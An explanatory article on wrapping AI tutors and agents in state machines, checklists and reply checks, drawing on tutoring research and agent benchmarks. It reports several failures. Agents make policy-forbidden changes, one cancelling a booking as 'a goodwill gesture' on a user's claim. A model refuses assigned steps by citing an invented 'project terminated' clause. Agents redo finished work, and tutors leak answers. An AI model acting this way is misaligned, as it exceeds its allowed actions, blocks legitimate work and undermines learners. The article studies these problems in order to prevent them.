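# Keeping an AI tutor on task with state machines, checklists and progression gates

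## What a rule-based wrapper does for an AI tutor

An AI tutor is a program that teaches through conversation. Recent ones generate their replies with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write plausible responses. In the simplest design, the prompt-only tutor, a teacher or developer writes instructions on how to tutor (the prompt), and no code enforces them. A rule-based wrapper is ordinary code around the model that keeps track of where the lesson stands and limits the model's decisions or replies. The technique is older than language models, and several of its ideas come from tutoring systems of the late 1990s.

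Suppose a teacher wants an AI tutor for adding fractions. The prompt tells the model to guide the learner through 1/3 + 1/4 without giving the answer, and to finish only after the learner has solved a second sum alone. The learner, Dana, first answers 2/7. The tutor asks whether 2/7 is more or less than 1/3, and Dana types "less i think? can you just show me". The tutor converts the fractions to 4/12 and 3/12, adds them to get 7/12, and asks whether that makes sense. Dana types "yeah". The tutor congratulates her on mastering fractions and ends the lesson, although she has not solved the first sum herself and was never given a second.

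With a wrapper around the same model, the code has a record that Dana is still looking for a common denominator when she asks to see the solution, so it tells the model to give only a hint about that step. The model drafts a reply that begins "Let's turn both into twelfths". The code finds the forbidden number, discards the draft and requests another. Dana instead sees the question "Which number is in both the three and four times tables?" She answers 12, converts both fractions and gets 7/12. When she types "yeah got it", the code keeps the lesson open because it has no record of her answering a second sum. The tutor sets 1/2 + 1/5, and the code lets the model say goodbye only after Dana answers 7/10.

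### The failures

Drift is any departure of the model's replies from the required sequence, move or subject. Dana's first lesson showed three kinds: leaks, skipped steps and premature advance. A leak is a reply that gives away an answer or step that the learner should have produced. Leaks can leave learners worse off once the tutor is gone. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) summarises a randomised school trial in which students with an unguarded chatbot did better in practice and worse on the later test. A skipped step is a part of the lesson that the teacher asked for and that never takes place. Premature advance means moving to a later step, or ending the lesson, before the learner has met the condition for it, such as when the tutor accepts "yeah" as evidence that the learner can add fractions. A tutor can also loop, repeating a question or circling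 a point without progress, or follow the learner off the subject, though neither happened in Dana's case.

The best figures on how often this happens in ordinary use come from *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It covers 900 conversations between adult users and 35 chatbots that college teachers had configured by writing prompts. A language model calibrated against human annotators labeled the failures. The bots missed a required step in 53.8% of conversations, did something the prompt expressly forbade in 16.6%, and gave a full solution before the learner had tried in 8.6%.

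That last figure is a weak guide to how tutoring bots behave, because most of the 35 bots answered questions about a syllabus or helped with tasks such as writing, where there is often no solution to give away. One bot, a physics tutor, gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations, which accounts for roughly four fifths of all the early answers in the collection. The figure for skipped steps should also be read with caution, because it includes missing greetings and closing summaries, which harm the learner less than missing exercises.

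Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan (2024) give a good example of a loop in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models*. They compared GPT-4 given only tutoring instructions with MWPTutor, their wrapper around GPT-4 for arithmetic word problems. Both tutors taught another language model playing the student. On a problem about a boy who wins and spends prize tickets, GPT-4 alone led the student into subtracting tickets one at a time. The student still had no correct answer after 29 tutor turns, while MWPTutor needed 6 turns to get it there.

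The same comparison found clear cases of premature advance. Across 45 harder problems, GPT-4 on its own failed to bring the learner to the right answer in 8, and in all 8 it accepted a wrong answer as correct, although its prompt contained the right one. The model dated from January 2024, and a current one would surely make fewer of these mistakes. But the *EduWild* conversations run to July 2026, so better models have not eliminated skipped steps.

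### Why a language model is prone to them

Training partly explains why models tend to give answers instead of asking questions. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) points to two causes. First, much of the text models learn from consists of questions followed by answers. Second, developers then reward replies that people prefer, usually judging one reply at a time, so an answer that helps immediately is rated above a question that helps three turns later.

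It is also hard to train a tutor not to give away answers. Macina and colleagues trained tutors with a reward that depended on how well a simulated learner did on a new problem. They hid the tutor's words from the learner during that test, so telling the answer did not raise the reward. A tutor trained on this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, because the reward did not penalize it for doing so. The researchers had to add a rule that cancelled the reward whenever the tutor gave away the solution.

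Specialised training can make a model a worse tutor. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of small models as tutors for block-based programming, a model specialised for writing code scored 52%, while two general-purpose models of the same family scored 78% and 79%. The specialised model had been instructed to withhold answers. The paper calls the result a "helpfulness compulsion" and suggests that training on human preferences may be the cause, but with so few models this is a guess.

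A tutor's refusals are also odd, because it has to withhold a harmless answer, such as 7/12, that the learner knows the tutor can work out and that the same model would rightly give to anyone else who asked. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon, by contrast, withholds something it should never produce. Pisan calls what the tutor has to do "refusal-under-knowledge" and judges prompts "necessary but not sufficient" for it, because a single prompt has to make the model warm, Socratic, accurate and unyielding at once.

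Liu and colleagues tested improved prompts on ten of their bots. They had 200 college students play the part of the intended user, half with the original bots and half with the improved ones. The new prompts added instructions against six common failures, an opening self-introduction, and a list of what the learner had to do, which a language model extracted from the teacher's prompt. Much of the bots' behavior improved. For example, the share of conversations in which the bot asked too many questions at once fell from 27.7% to 1.1%. But skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%, and early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

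A likely reason for the uneven result is that a model can count the questions in the reply it is writing, but detecting a skipped step requires tracking what has already happened. The added list named the learner's tasks but was never updated to show which were done, so the model had to work out progress from the transcript on every turn.

A few lines of code can keep the record exactly, with almost no overhead and in a form a developer can read. *StateWise* (2026) tested having the model keep the record itself, in general conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model already followed its standing instructions less reliably as the dialogue grew longer. Writing out the current rules before each answer made this worse, and its written record matched the true one 0.3% of the time. Frontier models of late 2026 would do far better.

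### The parts of a wrapper

Most wrappers contain a state machine, which is a fixed set of lesson states with rules for which state can follow another and under what condition. Dana's lesson needs five states. The terms below are common throughout the field, though some developers use other names.

| Term | Meaning | In Dana's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| State | A named point in the lesson with its own rules | Find a common denominator; convert; add; solve a second sum; finished |
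| Transition | A move from one state to another | From "convert" to "add" |
| Progression gate | A condition that must hold before the lesson may move to the next state | Dana has typed both 4/12 and 3/12 |
| Checklist | The wrapper's record of the points the learner has and has not yet settled | 1/3 converted; 1/4 still open |
| Tutor move | The kind of thing the tutor does in one turn, such as asking, hinting, correcting or telling | Hint at the conversion of 1/4 |
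| Reply check | A test on the model's draft before it reaches the learner | Reject any draft that contains 3/12 while that conversion is open |

A checklist can record more than which steps are finished. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), which concerns assistants that make bookings, defines the record as G = (V, E, σ, α). V is the set of steps. E is the set of prerequisites, written as pairs (u, v) in which step v requires step u. The function σ marks each step as TODO, BLOCKED, DONE or CANCELLED. The set α contains the finished steps that the user has explicitly allowed the assistant to repeat.

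The scheme adapts fairly easily to teaching. "Add" stays BLOCKED until "convert" is DONE. If Dana wants to go over denominators again, that step joins α, and the tutor may return to it without erasing her progress. It is harder to tell whether a step is done in tutoring than in a booking system, because a learner can type 3/12 by luck, while a booking either exists or doesn't.

### One turn through the wrapper

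Suppose Dana has found the 12 and is now converting. She types "4/12 and 4/12? pls just tell me".

The wrapper first turns the learner's message into a few labels that code can use. Here the labels would be an attempt at both conversions, with the values 4/12 and 4/12, and a request for the answer. Fixed code can pick out the numbers, but recognizing a request in a learner's own spelling usually requires a language model. In the system that Pisan built for two university programming courses, a small model assigns the labels. It may return only an intention from a fixed list, the lesson goals involved, and whether the message contains an attempt at code. A student who tricks this model can therefore get a message mislabeled, but cannot pass a new instruction to the rest of the system.

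Next, the code compares the two values with the stored ones and updates the state. It marks 1/3 as done, leaves 1/4 open and counts one failed try. The gate to "add" opens only when both conversions are done, so the lesson stays on the current step.

The wrapper then chooses the move. For example, it might give a hint after one failed try and the answer after the third. Many wrappers use a hint ladder, a list of kinds of help ordered from the least revealing to the full answer, and set a help ceiling, the highest rung allowed on a given turn. Pisan has ordinary code set the ceiling from the learner's stored progress. The code doesn't receive the learner's messages, so writing "Pls just tell me" has no effect on the ceiling. A second small model then suggests how to open the reply, but it cannot raise the ceiling.

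The main model generates text only at this point. The wrapper sends it the current step, the chosen move, the points already settled and the recent conversation. For example, MWPTutor supplied the steps solved so far and the last four utterances. The model might then write, "4/12 is right for one third. For the quarter, what do you multiply 4 by to get 12?"

The wrapper checks the reply before Dana sees it. Fixed code looks for 3/12 and 7/12, and would miss "three twelfths" unless someone had included that wording. A second model can catch the paraphrase, but it requires an extra call and makes some mistakes of its own. Pisan uses both: a fixed detector removes solution code, and on risky turns a judge model compares the draft with what the ceiling permits. If the judge model finds a fault, the tutor model gets one more attempt with the fault named. If the new draft still triggers the detector,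 the student receives a stock pointer to the material. MWPTutor checked that a hint did not contain the result of the current calculation and that a reply meant to give the result did.

Last, the wrapper logs the turn. Pisan's log records the help allowed, the help given, the check results, the delay and the cost. A stronger model rechecks the risky turns overnight.

A wrapper is weakest at the reading step, because every later step relies on its labels. If that step marks a wrong answer as right, the gate opens as designed and the learner advances too early. The state machine also controls only which step and which move come next, so a model told to hint at the conversion can still give a bad hint or explain the conversion incorrectly. Both count as drift, even though the lesson stayed in the correct state.

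### AutoTutor and the price of a script

Researchers at the University of Memphis had a tutor of this kind running long before language models could write its dialogue. AutoTutor, which they began in 1997, asked questions that took about a paragraph to answer, such as why passengers in a car without headrests hurt their necks when another car hits them from behind. Its script divided the ideal answer into separate points, called expectations. The program used a statistical measure of similarity in meaning to compare what the learner had typed with each expectation, and counted the expectation as covered once the score passed a threshold. Only the learner's words counted, so the tutor could not cover an expectation by stating it. The question stayed open until the learner had covered every expectation.

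AutoTutor used a network of dialogue states to choose its next move. When the learner had not yet covered a point, the main sequence was a pump, a hint, a prompt and then an assertion. A pump asks for more ("What else?"). A hint is a question that leads towards the missing idea, here perhaps what inside the neck gets damaged. A prompt, in this older sense, leaves a blank for a single missing term ("The ligaments and the what?"). An assertion states the point. The learner does as much of the work as possible, and the sequence stops as soon as the point is covered. *Auto tutor* (Graesser, 2005) reports learning gains of about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly one letter grade. The size of the gain depended on the test and on what the comparison group did.

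AutoTutor could hardly leak an answer by accident, because people had written its hints, prompts and assertions in advance for every question in every subject. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Opening the Door to Non-programmers* (Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, 2004) for the estimate that one hour of interaction with a student took an expert over 100 hours to author. The estimate is for computer tutors of that era in general, and it excludes the design of the teaching method, which a team does once for a whole subject. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) describes tools that let tutor authors demonstrate solutions on screen instead of programming them. It estimates that this cut development cost by a factor of 4 to 8, although someone still had to work through the problems by hand.

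Language models removed most of that labour, but also the guarantee that a person had approved each sentence. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues left the teaching method to people, as a state machine modelled on AutoTutor with the same four moves, and had GPT-4 write the script. Given a problem and its final answer, GPT-4 wrote several step-by-step solutions. Code discarded those with faulty arithmetic or the wrong result and merged the rest into a tree of steps, and GPT-4 then wrote the hints and prompts for each step. They don't report how many hours this takes, so it can't be compared with the earlier figure.

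On the 45 harder problems, the version of MWPTutor that called GPT-4 during the lesson led its simulated learner to the right answer every time without revealing it, while GPT-4 alone did so 37 times. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that the wrapper sometimes rejected a correct answer and held back learners who solved two steps in one message. They decided that neither system was good enough yet to try on real students.

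## Deciding how strongly the rules should bind the model

When MWPTutor rejected a correct answer, the learner was stuck, because the code had the last word. A developer can give the code less power than that. Suppose Dana has converted 1/3 to twelfths but not 1/4. The wrapper can use its record of this at four strengths:

- **Transcript.** The model gets only the conversation, rereads it on every turn and works out what is left to do. A prompt-only tutor runs this way.
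- **Checklist.** The wrapper adds an accurate list to each message: "1/3 converted, 1/4 open". The model decides what to do about it.
- **Instruction.** The code works out what the record implies and tells the model: "1/4 is still open. Give a hint about it. Do not start the addition." The model can still ignore this.
- **Refusal.** The code gives the same instruction and also blocks any move to the addition while 1/4 is open.

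### A test of all four strengths

Developers usually build a system at one strength and test it as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much the strength matters. Zhang, Kweon and Han compared all four strengths with the same model and tasks in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (September 2026). They tested agents, which are models that carry out work for a user, so the results apply only partly to tutors.

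Each test gave the agent a written plan for a purchasing project, with up to 18 steps and the prerequisites of each. A script simulated the user for 44 turns, requesting steps out of order. Partway through, it cancelled one step and changed some prerequisites. Every project contained the same traps: two requests for steps that were not ready, two new requests for finished steps, and a question about the cancelled step. The script also gave one explicit order to redo finished work, which the agent was supposed to follow.

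For the instruction and refusal versions, the agent's own model turned the plan into the record of steps, prerequisites and statuses described earlier. On each turn, a separate call to the model, known as the matcher, identified which step the user was asking about. The checklist version received an error-free record instead, so any failure there came from how the model used the record.

The code marked a step as done only when the agent's reply included a receipt. The receipt consisted of the step's completion code, which appeared only in the plan, and the work-order number from the current request. The code ignored old receipts and claims that the work was finished without a receipt. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for long computer tasks, also checks a claim of completion before recording it, and lists any missing evidence as a requirement still to be met.

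Zhang and colleagues sorted the agents' mistakes into six kinds. The last column translates each into Dana's lesson.

| Error | In the project | In Dana's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeating a finished step without an order to redo it | Making Dana convert 1/3 again |
| Superseded | Doing a cancelled step | Setting an exercise that the teacher has dropped |
| Premature | Doing a step before its prerequisites | Starting the addition while 1/4 is open |
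| Omission | Failing to do a requested step that is ready | Never setting the second sum |
| Unrequested | Doing a different step from the one requested | Explaining subtraction when Dana asks about denominators |
| Refused redo | Declining an explicit order to repeat a step | Declining to go over denominators again |

A project counted as a strict success only if the agent made none of these errors from start to finish.

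In one of the traps, an accurate record did not stop the agent from repeating a completed step. The agent had obtained an insurance certificate on turn 15 of a ten-step project. On turn 20, the user mentioned the delivery insurance again and gave a new work-order number, but did not ask for anything to be redone. The agent should have confirmed that the certificate existed. With only the transcript, it booked the work a second time. It did the same with the checklist, even though it wrote "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed". When it received a message from the code saying that the step was done and not to repeat it, it confirmed the earlier booking without making another.

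The table shows the share of ten-step projects that ended in strict success. Each figure is based on 128 projects. Qwen3-235B is a large open model, and Qwen3.6-35B is a smaller, newer one. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its working before each reply.

| Strength | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
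| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The refusal scores are high partly because the code rejects bad bookings. A trivial program that books every request without reading it scores 0.99 with the same code checking its bookings. The 0.98 therefore mostly measures how accurate the record was.

The scoring also exaggerates some of the gaps. An agent that quoted a completion code while declining the work ("cancelled, no action will be taken") was marked wrong as if it had booked the work. When the researchers stopped counting such cases, the first column became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The checklist then looks much better, and the difference between instruction and refusal is small enough to be due to chance.

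### Why a model ignores an accurate checklist

To find out why agents repeated finished work, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 of these trap turns with Qwen3-235B, changing one thing at a time. With nothing changed, the model booked the finished step again in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist to the user's message cut this to 10%, and adding the instruction cut it to 1%. Rewording the agent's original booking as ordinary prose raised repeats to 36%, and erasing that reply raised them to 79%. The model apparently relied on the booking line it had written itself. In most of the replies that repeated a step, the model checked that the step's prerequisites were met and went ahead without mentioning that the step was already finished.

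In another version, the agent kept its own list of finished and cancelled steps, and the wrapper showed the list back to it on every turn without checking it. Surprisingly, strict success was higher with this list (0.70) than with the accurate checklist (0.55). The researchers suggest that writing down a status affects a model's behavior more than reading one does.

I would not rely much on this result, though, because the gap shrinks to 0.81 against 0.79 under the more lenient scoring. The agent's own list also did little to prevent the remaining repeats, since 24 of 26 involved a step the agent had already marked as done. The small model in *StateWise* could hardly keep a record. Asking a tutor to end each reply with a status line takes little effort and may help, but the wrapper still needs its own record.

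Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, cut strict success from 0.84 to 0.39. The refusal version fell from 0.98 to 0.66. The code still blocked the wrong bookings, but the agent more often failed to make the right ones.

### What reasoning changed

With reasoning, Qwen3-235B did almost as well from the transcript as it did under much stronger control in the ten-step projects, where no increase in control made a statistically clear difference. The checklist still helped in harder projects with fifteen steps and more prerequisites, raising the model's score from 0.63 with the transcript to 0.88.

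Reasoning helped only when the plan included the rule that each step should happen once. An earlier version of the plan omitted it, and the transcript score was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.29 with it. With the same plan, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 projects from the transcript when it used reasoning. It completed all 32 once the rule was added. A developer should therefore write the rule down and test the model before building anything to enforce it. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any in this study and may need little help keeping steps in order.

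Reasoning also produced a new kind of error. Across the refusal runs, Qwen3-235B sometimes refused a step the code had just assigned, and the code could not force it to comply. In nine cases, it cited a nonexistent "project terminated" clause.

### Where enforcement gains little or does harm

Zhang and colleagues also tested refusal on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The agent's model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and code rejected any booking change that broke one. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 39% to 54% for Qwen3-235B. For Qwen3.6-35B it rose from 73% to 75.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

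Qwen3-235B attempted a forbidden change in 24% of its conversations, while Qwen3.6-35B did so in only 3.5%. When Qwen3.6-35B made a mistake, it usually entered the wrong flight or payment details in a change that the policy allowed, and the rules could not detect that error.

Weaker controls helped Qwen3-235B about as much as refusal did. It scored 0.52 when the code showed it the relevant facts about a booking, and 0.49 when the code gave a warning that the agent could override by repeating its request. Refusal prevented more violations. The agent made 26 forbidden changes with no control, 4 when it saw the facts, 8 with the warning and none under refusal. In one override, it cancelled a booking as "a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation. A learner could make a similar claim to a tutor by typing "my teacher said you can show me".

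Refusing actions in code did harm on PM-Bench, which simulates a week in which an agent must remember to act when a cue appears. A separate model call judged from free text whether a cue had appeared. When the code refused every action that this call had not approved, Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.55, compared with 0.63 from the transcript and 0.72 with the checklist. The call had recognized only 37% of the actions that were due, so about 17 of the 22 actions that the code refused in each run were correct. Qwen3-235B also did best with the checklist, scoring 0.77, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 with the stronger controls. These results come from repeated runs of a single simulated week. I would still give them more weight for tutoring than the purchasing projects, because deciding whether a learner has understood something is more like spotting a cue in a story than looking up a receipt.

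Even in those projects, strong control depended on interpreting the user's requests correctly. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%. It matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a neighboring step, for example. After such an error, the code could report that unfinished work was already done, and the agent would skip it. The drop in accuracy was small, but strict success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 under refusal and from 0.92 to 0.58 under instruction, while the transcript and checklist scores did not change significantly. Learners' typos and half-finished sentences will probably be harder to interpret than a model's tidy rewordings.

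### What carries over to a tutor

Rules about order and prerequisites carry over to a lesson almost unchanged. Code can also track repetition, but that rule has to be looser than it is for purchases, where repeating a step wastes money, because a second conversion may be the practice Dana needs.

The biggest difference is that no record confirms that a learner has understood, since a correct answer may be luck. The section "Deciding when the learner may move on" covers the evidence for understanding.

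Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, assume that a tutor cannot observe the learner's knowledge directly. A small trained program chooses the next topic, and a language model teaches it and judges whether each answer shows understanding. Simulated learners reached full mastery more often, and in fewer turns, than when a frontier model did everything. But the simulated learner used to train the program could not answer correctly on a topic until it had mastered all the prerequisites, so the order of topics was bound to matter. The program also relies on the language model's judgement of each answer, so separating the two jobs does not remove the problem of working out what the learner knows.

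Who does the work also matters in a lesson. In a version of the purchasing test with real software tools, the user sometimes asked Qwen3.6-35B for a step before its prerequisites were complete. The agent would complete them itself and then do the step. The code allowed this because each action met the rules by the time the agent took it. A tutor that converts both fractions for Dana and then starts the addition would pass the same check. The record must therefore count only what the learner has done, as AutoTutor's did.

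### Refusing a bad reply does not produce a good one

A tutor that is stopped from sending a bad hint still has to produce a good one. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) shows how much such guidance matters in telephone and internet support, where an agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check whether it worked. With another model playing the customer and no controls in place, GPT 5.4 got 19% of tasks right in all four attempts. Checking each change that the agent proposed to make to an account raised this only to 20%. The figure rose to 61% when a second model followed a map of the whole procedure and told the agent which step came next.

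The map was of little use without the second model. On a smaller set of the same tasks, putting the map in the agent's own prompt raised the score from 0.25 to 0.33, while the full system reached 0.68. In online retail, the same change lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.35.

The check on account changes failed because most of the mistakes came earlier, in the diagnosis and advice. In Kang and colleagues' formal account, even a check that never makes a mistake guarantees that the agent follows the procedure only if it examines every possible first departure before that departure takes effect. In tutoring, almost any reply could be the first departure. A rule that stops the tutor from ending the lesson early doesn't prevent it from giving the answer away in an explanation five turns earlier.

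When the code refuses a reply, the learner must still receive one. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a wrapper that replaces a rejected draft with a fallback suited to the chosen tutor move. The timing of the refusal notice also matters. In one set of purchasing runs, Qwen3.6-35B received the notice only on the next turn, and 70 of its 86 refused bookings looked complete to the user. When the code requested a new reply before the user saw anything, no refused bookings looked complete, and strict success stayed about the same.

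Enforcement adds little delay or expense. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that checking an action against fixed rules took a median of 0.19 milliseconds on the server with 32 agents running at once, and that model costs changed by under 4% on average. In the purchasing projects, instruction and refusal used no more text than the transcript alone, even with the matcher included, because the agent's replies were shorter. The checklist used about a third more text than the transcript alone. The main drawback of refusal is that it blocks some correct actions.

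### How small error rates add up

If a tutor has probability p of following its rules on each turn, and errors are independent, its chance of getting through n turns without an error is pⁿ. A tutor that follows its rules on 98% of turns therefore has about a 67% chance of getting through a 20-turn lesson without an error (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). In a class of thirty, around ten learners would have a lesson with at least one error. For 90% of lessons to be free of errors, the tutor would have to follow its rules on about 99.5% of turns.

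*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many turns a model can complete without an error. If the model gets each turn right with probability p, it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) turns with probability s. At 98% per turn, the chance of an error-free lesson falls to one half after about 34 turns.

Real errors are not independent, which can make the estimate inaccurate, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out. In a rough check using the purchasing projects, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of scored turns correctly when working from the transcript. Each ten-step project had 16 scored turns, so the formula predicts that 22% of projects (0.91¹⁶) would be free of errors, but 38% were. The errors were concentrated in fewer projects than independent errors would have been.

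Errors may bunch partly because they lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models became on later turns, and this affected larger models too. Qwen3 models that used reasoning were unaffected. Removing the earlier history helped models without reasoning, which supports sending a tutor the wrapper's record and the last few turns instead of the whole conversation.

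The formula also treats every error as equally serious, even though a tutor can recover from a clumsy question on the next turn but cannot take back an answer it has revealed. Taking even a few decisions away from the model can greatly increase the share of error-free lessons. If code reliably prevented three quarters of the errors in the 98% example, and the model wrote acceptable replies instead, that share would rise from 67% to about 90%.

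### A rule for choosing

For each decision, a developer can start with the transcript and move to a stronger control only if test conversations show that the model gets that decision wrong. Refusal is justified only when the code can settle the matter from its own record and stopping violations prevents more harm than mistakenly blocking correct actions causes. The second condition is easy to check once a developer has counted the wrong and correct actions blocked. On PM-Bench, the code blocked about 17 correct actions by Qwen3.6-35B while stopping 5 wrong ones, so refusal was worthwhile only if a wrong action was more than three times as harmful as a missed correct one.

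In Dana's lesson, refusal suits the decision to end. The code can check whether the tutor has set a second sum and whether Dana has typed 7/10, and if it wrongly refuses to end the lesson, she only does one extra exercise. Instruction suits the choice of step and the kind of help, because the code can choose these but the model has to write the hint. Pisan divides the work similarly, with code setting the maximum amount of help and a model writing the reply.

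If Dana explains that "the bottoms have to match", the model has to judge from free text whether she understands why. The wrapper should show the model the checklist and let it ask another question, rather than lock the lesson based on one reading of her answer. Tone and choice of examples can stay in the prompt. If two levels of enforcement do equally well in testing, the weaker one is better because it is less likely to hold back a learner who is right.

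## Writing the lesson as states and transitions

Code can only instruct or refuse according to its own account of the lesson, and someone has to write that account before the first learner arrives. The work has five parts:

1. Split the task into steps small enough for one answer to settle each.
2. List the orders in which a learner may take the steps.
3. Attach tutor moves to each step, from the least help to the most.
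4. Define where the lesson goes after a right answer and after a wrong one.
5. Make sure that every state has a way out.

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues use a problem about two old coats to explain how MWPTutor does this. Mikhael buys one coat for $200 and another for $250, cleans and mends them, and sells each at a 20% profit. How much money does he make?

### The two coats in full

A learner can reach the answer, $90, by adding the two prices and taking 20% of the total. She can also work out the profit on each coat, in either order, and add the two profits. The two branches have five steps in total. For each step, the tutor has three moves: asking for the result, describing the calculation and giving the answer. These correspond to AutoTutor's hint, prompt and assertion.

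Five steps times three moves gives 15 states, one for each cell below.

| Branch and step | Ask | Describe | Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total first: cost | What did both coats cost? | Add 200 and 250 | 450 |
| Total first: profit | What is the profit on that? | Take 20% of 450 | 90 |
| Coat by coat: first coat | What is the profit on the $200 coat? | Take 20% of 200 | 40 |
| Coat by coat: second coat | What is the profit on the $250 coat? | Take 20% of 250 | 50 |
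| Coat by coat: sum | What is the profit on both? | Add 40 and 50 | 90 |

A right answer moves the lesson to the next step on the same branch, starting again at "ask". A wrong answer keeps the lesson on the same step and moves it one column to the right. Suppose the learner correctly gives 450 as the cost, and the tutor asks for the profit. She answers 20, so the tutor tells her to take 20% of 450. She answers 90, and the lesson ends because no step follows. If she had answered wrongly again, the tutor would have told her the answer and waited for her to repeat it.

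The working system also has to find out which branch the learner is on. It starts by asking "What should be the next step?", an open question of the kind AutoTutor calls a pump. Code then compares the numbers in her reply with every step that could come next. If the reply contains a step's result, the code counts that step as done. If it contains all the numbers that go into a calculation, such as 200 and 250, the code treats the reply as a proposal and asks her to do the calculation. Otherwise, the code picks the step whose wording is most similar to the reply and gives the hint for that step.

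Fifteen states are enough only if the wrapper also keeps a checklist. When the learner gets 50 for the second coat, the next step depends on whether she has already done the first, and the current state's name doesn't record that. MWPTutor avoids the problem by storing solutions as a tree, in which paths split but never rejoin. Each order then needs its own path, so the coats need eight steps and 24 states. Three coats would allow six possible orders for the separate profits, and four would allow 24. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues recognise this as a weakness and propose a graph whose paths can rejoin.

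Their other example, a history question, shows why a checklist is sometimes the only sensible choice. The learner has to name four causes of the First World War, and the tutor accepts any four from a list of six. The learner could name them in 360 different sequences (6 × 5 × 4 × 3), but a checklist needs only six entries and a rule that the lesson may end once four are settled. The tutor also uses different moves here, first asking for another cause, then for a missing key term, such as the name of the person assassinated, and finally revealing the point.

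The same method can organise a graph around the tutor's goals instead of the steps of a solution, as "Choosing the tutor's next move" explains.

### Making sure the lesson ends

In the coats table, a right answer always moves the lesson forward and a wrong answer always increases the help. The lesson therefore can't go back to a state it has left, and only the last column can repeat.

With the pump included, each step has four moves, so MWPTutor has a limit of 2 + 4S exchanges on a path with S steps. An exchange is one message from the tutor and one from the learner. The total-first branch has two steps, so its limit is 10 exchanges. A later version of MWPTutor writes its replies during the lesson and can give more than one reply in the same state. Its limit is 2 + 6S, or 14 exchanges for the same branch.

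The prize-ticket problem, on which GPT-4 looped for 29 turns, also takes two calculations, 49 − 25 = 24 and 24 + 6 = 30, so MWPTutor's limit for it is 10 exchanges. The prompt-only tutor was limited only by a cap of 60 messages per conversation, whatever the problem. It reached that cap on one of the 45 harder problems, after rejecting a correct equation and straying from the problem.

The formulas exclude the case where a learner won't repeat the answer even after the tutor has given it, which Pal Chowdhury and colleagues consider unlikely. A real learner might well ask "but why?" or leave the keyboard instead. The state machine then stays in the last column indefinitely.

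*CLARITY* (2025), which describes an assistant that directs patients to the right medical care, defines its state machine so that every user message leads to a next state. The transition function, δ: Q × W → Q, takes the current state from Q, the set of states, and an input from W, the set of possible user messages together with the conversation so far. It gives a next state for every combination of the two. The definition also includes a default state, a set of final states and a maximum number of attempts within a cycle. A tutor could use its default state to say that it hasn't understood and rephrase the question.

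When the student runs out of attempts, the tutor can move to the next step or suggest asking a teacher. If it moves on, the checklist should record that the tutor supplied the answer. Otherwise, running out of attempts lets the student advance prematurely.

A short program can find dead ends before any learner meets them. It starts from the finished state, follows the transitions backwards and marks every state it reaches. Any unmarked state has no route to the end. The last column of the coats table would pass this test because it has a way out, even if the learner never takes it, so the developer also needs a cap on attempts.

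### Writing replies in advance or during the lesson

Once the developer has defined the states, the model can write a reply for each one before the lesson or write replies during the lesson. MWPTutor exists in both forms.

For the stored version, GPT-4 turned each step into a question that didn't include the result or name the operation, then answered the question itself. If the answer matched the step's result, the system kept the question as the hint and the answer as the assertion, and asked GPT-4 for a further clue to use as the prompt. The system repeated any request whose output failed the checks.

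Stored replies can't introduce a new mistake during a lesson, and the tutor can run without an internet connection. A teacher could read all 15 replies for the coats in a few minutes and correct a bad one without changing the others. But the replies can't refer to anything the learner has said. In the tests, every stored hint began "Tell me this instead:", and the researchers found the tutor monotonous and dry.

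The live version can respond to a particular mistake and offer encouragement, but no one approves its sentences. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found no invented facts in its 45 test conversations, but warn that they could occur.

A developer can also combine the two by storing the replies that give an answer, which hardly need to vary, and generating hints live, since they gain the most from drawing on the learner's own words. Even the live MWPTutor uses a fixed sentence for its pump.

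### How MWPTutor did in 2024

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, and they instructed their simulated learner not to give up its wrong answer without a good reason.

They measured success, S, as the share of conversations in which the learner eventually gave the right answer. Telling, T, was the share in which the learner succeeded only after the tutor had stated the answer. A tutor can easily raise S by telling more, so they combined S with S − T, the share of successes without telling. The tutoring score is the harmonic mean of the two:

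score = 2S(S − T) / (2S − T)

The table gives the results for the 45 harder problems. MetaMath-13B was a small open model trained for mathematics.

| Tutor | Success | Telling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWPTutor, live replies, GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MWPTutor, stored replies, GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
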